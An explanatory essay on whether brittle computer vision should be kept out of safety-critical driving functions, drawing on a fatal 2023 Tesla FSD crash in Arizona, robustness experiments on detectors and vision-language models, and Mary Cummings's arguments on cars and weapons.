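# Should Brittle Technologies Be Kept Out of Safety-Critical Roles? Computer Vision and Autonomous Driving

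## The question and the background it needs

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with identifying what a camera sees. Carmakers use it to find lanes, vehicles and pedestrians, and in some cars software brakes and steers based on the results. The technology can be brittle, meaning it works well within a range of conditions but fails abruptly outside it, in ways that are hard to predict. Some engineers conclude that it should not be used anywhere a failure can kill someone. Others respond that every machine contains parts that fail, and that safety depends on the system around them.

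A crash in Arizona illustrates the disagreement. Just after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, two collided vehicles were blocking the left lane of Interstate 17 near Rimrock. A Toyota 4Runner stopped, and two people got out to help with the traffic, according to the state police statement in azbikelaw's *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. A Tesla Model Y was approaching, heading towards low sun, using Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's software for steering and controlling speed under a driver's supervision. Carscoops reports that in the car's video, sunlight completely hides the roadway, though a car in the right lane slows down and a bystander waves at traffic to slow down too. The Tesla hit the 4Runner and one of the helpers, 71-year-old Johna Story. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes hers as the first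 known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation technology.

FSD relies on cameras alone to detect what lies ahead, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA is investigating this crash and others in glare, fog and dust. Whether a camera should have been given this task at all is hard to answer quickly, because the police attributed the crash to sun in the driver's eyes. The same light that spoiled the camera image also dazzled the driver, who was supposed to make up for the camera.

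### From image to brakes

A camera produces a grid of numbers many times a second, each measuring how much light fell on one point of the sensor. A neural network has to identify the cars, road and other things in that grid. The network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable values, which its developers set by training: an algorithm runs the network on images that people have already labelled, scores its mistakes, and adjusts the values to lower the score. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, lists the mistakes that go into the score: missing an object, giving it the wrong type, and putting it in the wrong place.

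In use, the network typically outputs a list of objects, each with a type, position and confidence value. The developers choose the confidence threshold below which the software drops an entry. Raising the threshold makes the car brake for fewer shadows but miss more faint objects.

The software then compares successive images to estimate how each object is moving, and predicts where it will be over the next few seconds. The National Academies point out that good prediction must account for social conventions as well as physics, since a driver at a junction may wave another through. A planner picks a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and a controller turns the plan into braking and steering. Engineers and regulators call this sequence object and event detection and response. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines it as detecting, recognising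 and classifying objects and events, preparing to respond, and responding. Some newer systems use one network trained to do several of these steps together, which blurs the boundaries between the steps, but these systems depend on the image just as much.

Low sun disrupts the first step by driving many neighbouring points of the sensor to their maximum value, which erases the contrast between the dark rear of a stopped car and the bright road around it. Changing the exposure can recover some of that contrast, as NHTSA notes in the letter. Where it cannot, the network has no outline to work from, and it gives the stopped car a low confidence value or leaves it out. Every later step may then work perfectly on a false description. The predictor makes no prediction for the car, the planner treats the lane as free, and the controller holds the speed. No later step can restore the missing car without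 information from another source, such as a radar or a driver.

Detecting an obstacle late can be nearly as bad as missing it. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. Each second of delay before braking adds another 30 metres. If the car starts braking 60 metres from the obstacle, it hits it at about 13 metres per second (30 mph), which is fast enough to kill someone standing there.

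Misclassification causes this kind of delay. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, the perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. The likely reason is that each type of object has different expected movements, so each new label changes the forecast of where the object will be.

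False detections are also dangerous, because a detector that reports an obstacle on an empty road may stop the car where drivers behind don't expect it. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes two Teslas that stopped on busy freeways and were struck from behind by vehicles whose drivers died. Records suggest that driver assistance was active within 30 seconds of the impacts. The crashes show that braking when in doubt is not always a safe response to poor vision, although the records don't establish why the cars stopped.

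### Functions, conditions and who is driving

A safety-critical function is a task in a larger system whose failure can directly or indirectly injure or kill people. The same camera can be used for tasks that are safety-critical and tasks that are not. A washed-out picture spoils a video of a scenic drive, but it can kill someone if the camera has to find stopped vehicles at motorway speed. Safety engineers also grade safety-critical functions by how much depends on them. The National Academies give the example that traffic lights at an intersection might need only the lowest of four "safety integrity levels", while an airliner's electronic flight controls would need the highest.

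A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speed, time of day) for which its makers designed it. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one particular neighbourhood in good weather. A maker could exclude driving into low sun from the domain, but this limit would protect people only if the car could tell that it had left its domain and then do something safe.

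Makers bring these matters together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the Arizona situation, the maker would have to identify the hazard (a stopped vehicle that the camera cannot pick out against the sun), explain what prevents the collision, provide tests showing that it works in that light, and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. The argument holds only for the conditions it covers, so tests run under cloudy skies give little support to a claim about glare.

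The safeguards against the collision depend heavily on who is driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into six levels. The table paraphrases the short descriptions of these levels in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). SAE warns that its formal definitions are longer than these descriptions.

| Level | What the feature does | What the human has to do |
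|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; at most warnings and momentary interventions | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise continually and intervene when needed |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | Take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | Nothing that safety depends on |
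| 5 | Drives under all conditions in which humans can | Nothing that safety depends on |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so a human must watch the road and intervene when needed. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must take over when alerted. Driverless operation, in which no human in the vehicle is responsible for driving, requires a Level 4 or 5 feature. The level describes the feature in use, not the vehicle, so one car can operate at several levels on a single trip.

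SAE also defines the human's role by how the system is designed, so a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. That makes sense for a taxonomy, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone will brake. In October 2025 a Changan saloon running in assisted mode in China's Jiangxi province failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane, and the collision killed a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the official investigation found that the main causes were over-reliance on the system and distracted driving. In its letter, NHTSA raises a related concern about the American crashes, that drivers may not have known that the software could not cope with the conditions or that they had to act.

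### Three positions on the same car

Opinion on cases like these falls into three positions.

Exclusion means that the technology may not perform the function, whatever safeguards its maker offers, until stated conditions change. Its supporters start with the reliability of the component itself. The National Academies observe that an error rate of 5 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, counts as excellent, while safety standards require failure rates below one in a billion from critical subsystems. They consider the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is rough, because mistakes per photograph and failures per hour of operation are different quantities, and a car gets many looks at the same obstacle. If each look failed independently 5 percent of the time, seven in a row would all fail less than once in a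 billion tries. But when the sun is low, the failures are not independent, because the same glare affects every frame.

The safeguards position allows an unreliable component if suitable limits, backups and monitors surround it. It starts from the design of the whole system and treats a 5 percent error rate as something designers should plan for. The National Academies offer examples of such safeguards. They suggest using radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) alongside cameras, and they want a vehicle to slow down and leave more room when its perception of its surroundings is uncertain.

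Someone who judges only the measured safety of the whole system asks how often the complete vehicle, including any people and equipment that belong to it, hurts anyone, and how badly, whether it uses cameras or radar. They can appeal to the usual engineering definition, on which a system is safe when its risk, a combination of the frequency and severity of harm, is below what society tolerates. They can also argue that a technology that sometimes fails in glare might still reduce the number of deaths on American roads, which Transport Topics reports was 40,901 in 2023, including Story's. But a safety record takes time to accumulate, and people on the road are exposed to the risk in the meantime.

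The three positions can disagree about the Arizona Model Y. A supporter of exclusion would have barred the car from relying on cameras to find stopped vehicles before it left the factory, and would hold that view even without the crash. A supporter of safeguards would ask whether the driver, or the software meant to notice a degraded image and issue a warning, could cope with low sun. NHTSA has framed its investigation in much this way, since it alleges a defect in detecting and warning of degraded visibility, not in the use of cameras itself. Someone who goes by the measured record would draw no conclusion from one death until it was compared with the miles driven.

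Changing the car affects each verdict differently. Tesla said in April 2025 that it would use FSD for driverless robotaxis, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. Removing the driver doesn't change the case for exclusion, since the camera is no better or worse. But it removes the main safeguard, so approval based on that safeguard would have to be justified again. It also makes the old record a poor guide, because the supervised miles include every occasion on which a driver stepped in. Adding radar instead might immediately satisfy someone who supports approval with safeguards, but someone who wants a track record would still have to wait for one.

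### What a rule can exclude

"Keep computer vision out" can mean three things. The first is banning the technology from cars altogether. That would remove lane-keeping, automatic braking that relies on camera images, and the cameras that check whether a driver is paying attention, so cars would lose useful functions in order to stop a dangerous one. The National Academies describe machine learning as already indispensable to the car industry. Very little of the serious argument is about a ban this broad.

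A rule can instead keep the technology out of one function. For instance, cameras might be allowed to warn of lane departure but not to decide whether the road ahead is clear at motorway speed. Such rules exist in other fields; the National Academies report that some safety standards explicitly forbid some applications of machine learning. The effect of such a rule depends on how narrowly it describes the function. A ban on detecting obstacles by camera would require most cars with automated features to be redesigned. If the ban applied only when driving into low sun, it would be close to an ordinary limit on the operational design domain, and a supporter of safeguards could accept it.

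The remaining option is to forbid sole reliance, where nothing else prevents harm if the component fails. Cameras could then be used to detect stopped vehicles, as long as something else would prevent the collision when they missed one. Most of the dispute is about this rule and the rule excluding a component from a single function, which are easy to confuse. Adding a radar can satisfy a ban on sole reliance, but it would not make the camera acceptable under a ban on using cameras for that function.

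It can be hard to say whether a given car relies solely on its cameras. A supervising driver counts as a second means of preventing a crash, so on paper the Model Y had one. But on Interstate 17 the sun was in the driver's eyes as well, and for those seconds the car may have had no working protection. The Changan driver did not have the sun as an excuse, and supervision still failed. A rule against sole reliance therefore has to specify the conditions in which the second means must work, including low sun.

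## What brittleness is, and whether it is inherent

Writing a rule that lists the conditions in which a backup must work requires knowing when the camera's software will fail. Critics who call computer vision brittle doubt that anyone knows this well enough. Some also call the brittleness inherent, which suggests that further engineering will not remove it.

### Two definitions

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Mary Cummings, then an engineering professor at Duke University, calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. One of her examples is speech software that understands a New Yorker but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. She doesn't specify how well a brittle algorithm must work within its assumptions, or how suddenly it must fail outside them.

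Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University defines brittleness more strictly in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). He calls a component brittle if it works very well within some bounds and breaks easily beyond them, and he doubts that deep neural networks clearly meet either condition.

His doubt about performance within the bounds rests on the same gap between error rates and safety standards that the National Academies describe. In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers got more than one image in a hundred wrong, even when the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. Software that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so it would need to get about 99.999997 percent of them right to fail only once in a thousand hours. One failure in a thousand hours is the most lenient level in aviation, and the most lenient level for cars is a thousand times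 stricter. This comparison is rough, like the National Academies', because one misread image is not a system failure, but it shows that a component can be too unreliable for a critical role without being brittle.

To test how easily networks break, Lohn altered 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten strengths each. He then tested five networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually as the alterations grew stronger, but in some cases it fell much faster. Blocking out many small patches reduced accuracy more than blocking out one large patch of the same total area, which is a concern for driving in snow.

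A gradual decline in average accuracy doesn't rule out abrupt failures on individual images. Suppose a network recognises each of 100 photographs until blur reaches a certain strength, then fails to recognise it at all, and that this breaking point differs between photographs. As blur increases, average accuracy will fall smoothly even though each failure is sudden. A car encounters one scene at a time, so the breaking point for that scene matters more to its passengers than how gradually average accuracy falls.

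Each definition also implies a different remedy. If software fails sharply at a known boundary, its maker can restrict it to conditions within that boundary. If it gets worse gradually, a monitor may have time to detect the decline. If it is too unreliable even in good conditions, it needs constant help.

### Brittleness and other faults

Cummings mentions the case of a network that fails to recognise a motorcycle because it is lying on its side after a crash. If the image is sharp, this is a case of brittleness, because the image contains the information and the network fails to use it. A better camera would not fix this. But if low sun saturates the camera and the outline of a stopped car vanishes from the image, the problem is a physical limit of the sensor, and the remedy is a better camera or another kind of sensor.

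One way to tell these apart is to show the recorded image to a person. If the person can't find the hazard either, the camera is at fault. A crash can involve both problems. In the Arizona video, the sun hid the roadway, but a slowing car in the next lane and a waving bystander were still visible, and a person might have guessed from them that something was wrong.

Engineers can also start from the camera. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, list 22 sources of camera degradation, including scratched lenses, windscreen distortion, saturation and low light. They propose recording whether each one changes pixel brightness or position. Before attributing a failure to the network, an investigator can use such a list to check whether the image was already damaged.

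Brittleness is different from a high average error rate. A detector that misses one pedestrian in five in all conditions is bad, but its failures are easy to anticipate. Brittleness is also different from immaturity, since more testing and repair might fix an unfinished product, while a finished one could still be brittle. Cummings argues that driverless cars are both immature and brittle.

Opacity means that people can't follow how a program reaches its output. It makes brittleness harder to diagnose, but a program can have one without the other. A short program that finds lanes by looking for white lines is easy to follow, but it would still fail in snow.

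Brittle failures usually aren't random. A trained detector normally gives the same output for the same image, so its mistakes are repeatable. They are unpredictable only because nobody knows beforehand which images will cause them. By contrast, engineers can't say when a worn electrical part will fail, but they can estimate how often such parts do.

### How a network fails on a clear image

The problem starts with training, which lowers a network's average error. That average weights the error rate in each condition by the condition's share of the training images. If overturned vehicles make up one image in 10,000, getting every one of them wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average. Developers usually test on images set aside from the same collection, as Lohn points out, so the rare condition is just as rare in the test.

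Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, overturned vehicles appear in only one image in 10,000 in the training and test data, but after a motorway crash they may appear in every frame for the next five seconds.

Training doesn't specify which features the network should use, either. Any pattern that predicts the label in the training images will lower the error. If nearly all the motorcycles in those images are upright and have a rider, then the rider and the upright posture can predict the label as well as the motorcycle's shape does. They stop working when the motorcycle falls over and the rider comes off. Surface texture is another shortcut. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Geirhos and colleagues, which found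 that reliance on texture makes networks less robust to distribution shift and that training them to rely on shape helps.

A network can also be confidently wrong. A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each label it knows, then converts the scores to confidence values by dividing exp(z) for each label by the sum of exp(z) over all labels. These values always add up to one, however strange the image. With raw scores of 4 for "bicycle" and 1 each for "car" and "person", the confidence in "bicycle" is 91 percent. That figure only measures how "bicycle" scored relative to the other two labels, so the object may not look much like any bicycle in the training images. Detectors can also give an unfamiliar object a low score for every label, in which case the software discards it.

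Collecting more data is the usual remedy. Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering", because each repair covers only one of very many gaps. Shahbeigi and colleagues sort camera faults into five groups and, after removing impossible combinations, count 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 possible camera states in them. If any state in one group can occur with any state in the others, there are about 80 million combinations, not counting variations in the road, traffic or weather. Most will be very rare, and many will be harmless. Engineers call this large collection of individually rare situations the long tail, and a fleet that drives enough miles will keep encountering new ones.

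### The classic experiments

Three lines of experiment gave computer vision its reputation for brittleness. One used familiar objects in odd positions. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rotated three-dimensional computer models of ordinary objects and searched for poses that a classifier would get wrong. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the search used the classifier's internal values. The experiment therefore showed that poses that fool the classifier exist, but not that a car would often encounter one.

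A later experiment, *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), also tested people. It used images of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated, without backgrounds. People and networks chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50 percent. Of five vision-only networks, four scored 100 percent on the upright objects and the fifth made one mistake. On the rotated objects, the best of the five scored 70.1 percent, while people with unlimited time scored 98.9 percent. The networks' results come close to Lohn's definition of brittleness, which requires excellent performance inside the bounds and a steep drop outside.

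The test was somewhat unfair to networks, because nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network had already misread. On the rest, the best vision-only network scored 82 percent, still far below people. The researchers also tested vision-language models, which learn from images and text and can answer questions about a picture. The GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP models had the same trouble with rotated objects, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 percent, almost as high as people.

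Other studies corrupted the image without changing the object in it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C, a standard test of corrupted ImageNet photographs. They found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the much more accurate ResNet networks that came later, so progress on clean photographs had brought little extra protection against corruption. Because the test includes three kinds of noise and four of blur but no hidden or rotated objects, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) proposed a broader one.

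In the most famous demonstration, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and caused a road-sign classifier to misread it in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of the video frames from a moving car. People would still have recognised the sign. But a classifier only labels an image of a sign that something else has already found, and driving systems more often use detectors, which locate and label objects in a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that such signs did not then fool detectors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, also judged the signs not yet dangerous to detectors, but noted that other attacks worked on detectors.

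### How far driving perception degrades now

Recent tests run detectors on road scenes, although the detectors date from 2015 to 2024. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear-day images, then tested them on images of fog, snow, rain and night. They scored each detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The table gives the percentage of its clear-day score that a detector lost, from the least affected of the five to the most affected.

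| Condition | All four types | Cars | People | Buses | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3 | 0–11 | 9–13 | 0 | 0–12 |
| Snow | 16–24 | 0–0.5 | 1–11 | 45–66 | 24–40 |
| Rain | 19–35 | 6–15 | 21–27 | 51–68 | 2–39 |
| Night | 50–63 | 22–34 | 35–49 | 77–88 | 73–91 |

A designer could hardly have predicted this pattern. Fog had almost no effect, and in snow the system still detected cars well but not buses. The figures for large vehicles are unreliable, because the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. The bad-weather images also come from a different collection, so a change of place or camera may account for part of the loss. The researchers deliberately left night images out of training, but carmakers can include them, so the experiment measures the effect of leaving a condition out of training rather than how well any car on sale detects objects at night.

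It also supports Lohn's complaint about performance in good conditions. YOLO11m, which scored highest of the detectors on clear days, found only 55 percent of the labelled people in the clear daytime images and 36 percent at night. The 19-point drop is a sign of brittleness, but missing 45 percent of people in clear daylight is ordinary unreliability.

In some detector designs, confidence values were more reliable than the theory of confident error might suggest. Mahin and colleagues compared each detector's average confidence with the share of its detections that were correct. The gap stayed below 0.03 in every condition for the three YOLO detectors, but for DETR, a transformer-based detector, it was 0.44 on clear days and reached 0.58 at night. This measure covers only the objects that a detector reports. A truck that the detector misses entirely has no confidence value to check, so a car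 with a well-calibrated detector can still hit it.

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested one of Cummings's own examples, a partly hidden stop sign, which she wrote is obvious to a human but impossible for an algorithm to interpret. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five detectors on its camera images. They required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign, the distance it needed to react and stop on a dry road. With a clear view in good weather, the detectors passed easily.

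When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign, in equally clear weather, average confidence was practically zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only within 13.55 metres. By the researchers' formula, braking alone takes about 12.4 metres, which leaves less than a tenth of a second to react. The sign could therefore be detected, contrary to Cummings's claim, but too late to be of use. In a similar scene on a rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then recovered. Such wavering could lead a planner to start braking and then release the brakes.

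Vassilev and colleagues also tested detectors on an altered stop sign. In bright, clear weather, average confidence in a sign with altered colours and texture fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and was still only 0.40 at the stopping distance. The reassuring finding from 2017 therefore no longer holds in general, although this sign was simulated and altered in a different way. The detectors were trained on everyday photographs rather than driving footage, which may exaggerate their weakness. A limited set of drives with a real vehicle showed similar degradation, but many of the simulated scenes caused no trouble.

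### Does machine learning lack top-down reasoning?

Cummings argues that all these failures occur because machine learning provides only bottom-up reasoning, while people also reason top-down. In bottom-up reasoning, a person builds a picture of the world from what they sense. In top-down reasoning, they use expectation and experience to fill in what their senses missed. For example, a driver who sees snow and a few bits of a lane line (bottom-up) infers where the rest of the line must be (top-down).

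She ranks driving tasks from least to most uncertain. Keeping within lane lines is a skill, and stopping at a visible stop sign means applying a rule. Recognising a sign behind a bush takes knowledge of how the world usually is, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expertise. In her view, machine learning works well on the least uncertain tasks, when the sensors are reliable, and fails as uncertainty rises. More examples don't help, because the systems lack an understanding of context and cause. She concludes that they should not be used in safety-critical roles without significant human oversight.

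Part of her argument is that vision algorithms typically use edge detection, which finds the transitions between light and dark, so the network has only clusters of lines where people see a tiger. This describes older, hand-designed vision programs better than current networks. Training sets the values in all the layers of a current network, and nobody programs it to extract edges. Early layers often do end up responding to edges, but also to colours and simple textures, and later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. Transformers such as DETR also relate each region of the image to every other region, so an object's surroundings can affect its label. The finding about texture also counts against her account, since a network that had only outlines could hardly depend too much on surface texture. Her wider claim doesn't depend on edge detection, though, because a network that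 relies on fur is as brittle as one that relies on lines if mud covers the tiger.

The comparison with people gives her some support. Ollikka and colleagues also showed people the objects for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by a pattern that cut off further viewing. People's scores on the rotated objects then fell towards those of the networks. Recognising an odd pose apparently takes extra mental processing after the first glance, which the vision-only networks lack. But the hurried people also made different mistakes from the networks, so this missing processing isn't the only difference between them.

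Vision-language models, on which developers now build driving systems, are the harder test of her claim because they learn from text what the world is usually like. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) studied Alpamayo R1, an Nvidia model that plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a reason for it, such as slowing because the vehicle ahead is braking. On clean images, its path was on average 2.00 metres from the one driven. The error was about 12 percent lower when the model wrote out its reasons than when the researchers suppressed them. This is at least a rudimentary use of context, which Cummings did not expect from machine learning in its current form.

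However, the use of context is fragile. Under the heaviest image noise, the average error rose only to 2.30 metres, but the written reason changed in 52.7 percent of cases. A single different word counted as a change, so some changes were trivial. Others could reverse the meaning, for instance from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane because the road is clear. The planned path moved by roughly 2.7 metres at a typical point when the reason changed, compared with 0.5 metres when it stayed the same. (Priyadershi and Frtunikj report 21.8 and 4.1 metres, which appear to combine the deviations at all 64 points of the path.) Each run took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre processor, during which a car at motorway speed would travel at least 240 metres.

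General knowledge can also hide a model's loss of visual evidence. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models small enough to be plausible in a car on several sets of driving questions, with artificial glare, fog, blur and lens blockage added to the images. Glare made hardly any difference on questions from French driving theory tests, where Qwen3.5-9B went from 55.8 to 56.4 percent. On questions about which objects were present, how many there were and where they were, the same model fell from 42.1 to 29.5 percent. This is probably because a model can answer many theory questions from general knowledge of driving, but has to see objects clearly to count and locate them.

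Mammen and colleagues also cite DriveBench, an earlier benchmark in which driving models relied heavily on language patterns when the image was poor. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) cites related findings of severe hallucination, in which a model describes things that aren't there. Human top-down reasoning has the same weakness, since people see what they expect. A driving model must detect when the image no longer supports its expectation, and the confidence values of these five models were a poor guide to that. On the theory questions, those values separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

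However, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) found that language-based driving models withstood damaged sensor data better than other learned planners, whose collision measure in extreme weather rose to about nine times the reference level. These figures are relative, and at least one language-based model looked stable partly because it already collided often on clean data. Still, Cummings's claim that machine learning has no top-down reasoning is now too strong. The recent measurements support her more cautious version, that it lacks the ability to "consistently consider context".

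### Three senses of "inherent"

Brittleness could be called inherent in the sense that it is provable for any system that learns from examples. A sound argument goes part of the way. For any finite set of training images, two programs can give the same answers on all of them and different answers on every other image, and the training images alone don't determine which program is right. So no amount of data guarantees good performance on unfamiliar scenes without an assumption about how new scenes resemble old ones. But this proves only that a guarantee is missing, not that failures will be common or sudden, and it applies equally to people, who also learn from limited experience. None of the experiments above provides a stronger proof, and Gemini's score on rotated objects is evidence against there being one. Gemini may have been trained on images of such poses, but if so, data can fix at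 least that failure.

"Inherent" could instead mean that brittleness belongs to a present architecture and will last until engineers replace it. The similar relative robustness of AlexNet and ResNet once suggested this, but the newer evidence is mixed. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, the most robust design kept 80 percent of its clear-day score on average across the four conditions and the least robust kept 69 percent, so architecture matters somewhat. But all five detectors lost at least half of their score at night, and they shared a training set with no night images. To show that the architecture is at fault, one would have to retrain the same designs on varied conditions and find the same collapse in other, unfamiliar conditions. The pose experiment doesn't single out an architecture either, since one vision-language model nearly matched people while others failed.

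The weakest sense is that today's systems are brittle, whatever the cause, and the evidence for this is better. In tests published in 2026, detectors got much worse in darkness or when a parked ambulance hid part of a sign, and some vision-language models got much worse in glare. The detectors were older designs, but the vision-language models were recent. These were all research models, since carmakers rarely let outsiders test their software this way. A commercial system may have better training and more sensors, but Vassilev and colleagues note that even the best self-driving cars show signs of brittleness in unusual road conditions.

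The evidence therefore shows that brittleness is a persistent weakness of current systems, but not that it is inherent. Nobody knows how to remove it completely. Anyone who wants to exclude computer vision because it is brittle has to rely on measurements of particular models, and repeat them whenever the models change.

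## The argument for exclusion, premise by premise

Someone with precise measurements of a model's brittleness could not yet conclude that carmakers should keep it away from the brakes. Brittleness is only the first of five premises that the conclusion needs:

1. The technology fails unpredictably outside familiar conditions.
2. The function will expose it to such conditions.
3. A failure there can kill.
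4. No available safeguard reliably catches the failure in time.
5. The benefit of using the technology for this function does not justify the remaining risk.

If all five hold, the technology should not have the function.

The first three premises are also true of human drivers. People misjudge unfamiliar scenes, driving eventually presents them, and the mistakes can kill. Yet hardly anyone wants to ban human driving, so these three premises can't justify exclusion without the other two.

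If the Arizona Model Y had carried a second sensor that detected stopped vehicles in any light and applied the brakes, the car would have stopped even though the camera missed the Toyota. There would then be little reason to forbid the camera, and the argument would fail because premise 4 would be false.

Automatic emergency braking, which brakes a car when its camera detects a pedestrian, shows why the argument needs premise 5. If the driver and the camera both miss a pedestrian at night, nothing else will stop the car, so premise 4 is true. But that pedestrian would also have died without the camera, and on other nights the system brakes in time. Unless it often brakes for no reason, removing it would cause more deaths.

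The word "unpredictably" in premise 1 matters too. If a maker knew exactly when its camera failed, it could leave those conditions out of the operational design domain, and premise 2 would no longer hold.

Some invented figures show how the premises combine. Suppose a car meets a stopped vehicle in low sun once in 100,000 miles, and the camera misses one in 100 of these vehicles. The supervising driver fails to react to one in 20 of the camera's misses, and one in ten of the resulting collisions kills someone. Multiplying these gives one death per 2 billion miles. But suppose the figure for the driver comes from tests in ordinary light, and in low sun the driver fails to react to half of the camera's misses. The result is then one death per 200 million miles with the same camera. So a safeguard that is reliable on average may not be enough if it is less reliable in the conditions where the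 camera fails.

### Cummings on cars and weapons

Cummings has defended several versions of this argument. Her 2021 article makes an exception for systems with "significant human oversight", so in that version a human supervisor can make premise 4 false. She also warns that demanding perfection could sacrifice the technology's benefits, and she gives examples of uses that may be worthwhile despite its flaws. One is a robotic arm that helps an aircraft's pilot with nonessential tasks, where a failure would presumably not endanger the flight. Another is a slow driverless shuttle in a protected environment, which encounters fewer unexpected situations and does less damage in a collision.

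She wants proof of maturity before deployment, measured on NASA's nine-step scale of technology readiness. A system reaches level 6 when a prototype works in a relevant environment and level 7 when it works in a realistic one. She put driverless cars at level 6 because they had performed well in places like Arizona and California but not reliably in rain, snow or low sun. However, she requires the cars to handle all kinds of weather because they need to for "broad market appeal", which is a commercial standard. A company that operated only in dry weather, and could keep to that limit, might be ready for the service it offers.

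In a later paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Cummings asks governments to forbid generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, from controlling or guiding any weapon. Her main concern is hallucination. She proposes a moratorium until developers can predict hallucinations reliably and have access to real-world test facilities. She thinks developers can learn to predict hallucinations even if they can't eliminate them. For instance, if shadows made hallucinations more likely in tunnels, a car could use brighter headlights there.

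Human supervision doesn't compensate for the technology's errors in this case. Weapons act too quickly for an operator to check each decision, and a model that often hallucinates would flood its operators with false information. Overloaded operators are prone to automation bias, which means following a machine's recommendation without question. The safeguard that Cummings relied on in 2021 is therefore missing.

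Cummings then extends the prohibition to "any safety-critical system in general", with much less argument. Her case against supervision depends on speed, and not every safety-critical task is fast. She counts medical transcription as high-risk, but a doctor may have hours to check a transcript. The extension would also bar the self-driving cars that developers are building on vision-language models, though she notes that self-driving cars don't necessarily contain generative AI, "at least for now".

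Predictability is also a questionable condition for lifting the ban. She cites hallucination rates of 28.6 percent for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58 percent in legal analysis. These models are now years old, but a newer model with a far lower rate would still be banned if nobody could predict its remaining errors. That seems too strict, since unpredictable failures may be tolerable if they are rare enough. She also says neural networks give different outputs each time they run on the same input. Language models often do, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. Trained detectors normally give the same output each time, but their mistakes are still hard to predict.

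Cummings (2026) seems to move away from prohibition in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. She recommends "rigorous governance and testing protocols rather than outright bans" for AI-enabled weapons, though she still calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for them. Because these weapons move too fast for people to oversee, she wants people to certify the software beforehand through much better testing.

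The three papers are mostly consistent because they concern different technologies. One accepts the use of machine learning in general under human supervision. Another would keep generative AI from controlling anything safety-critical until its errors become predictable. The third opposes a ban on all AI-enabled weapons, which are a broader category. Most of the AI in these weapons today follows hand-written rules, so opposing that ban is compatible with supporting a moratorium on weapons that use generative AI.

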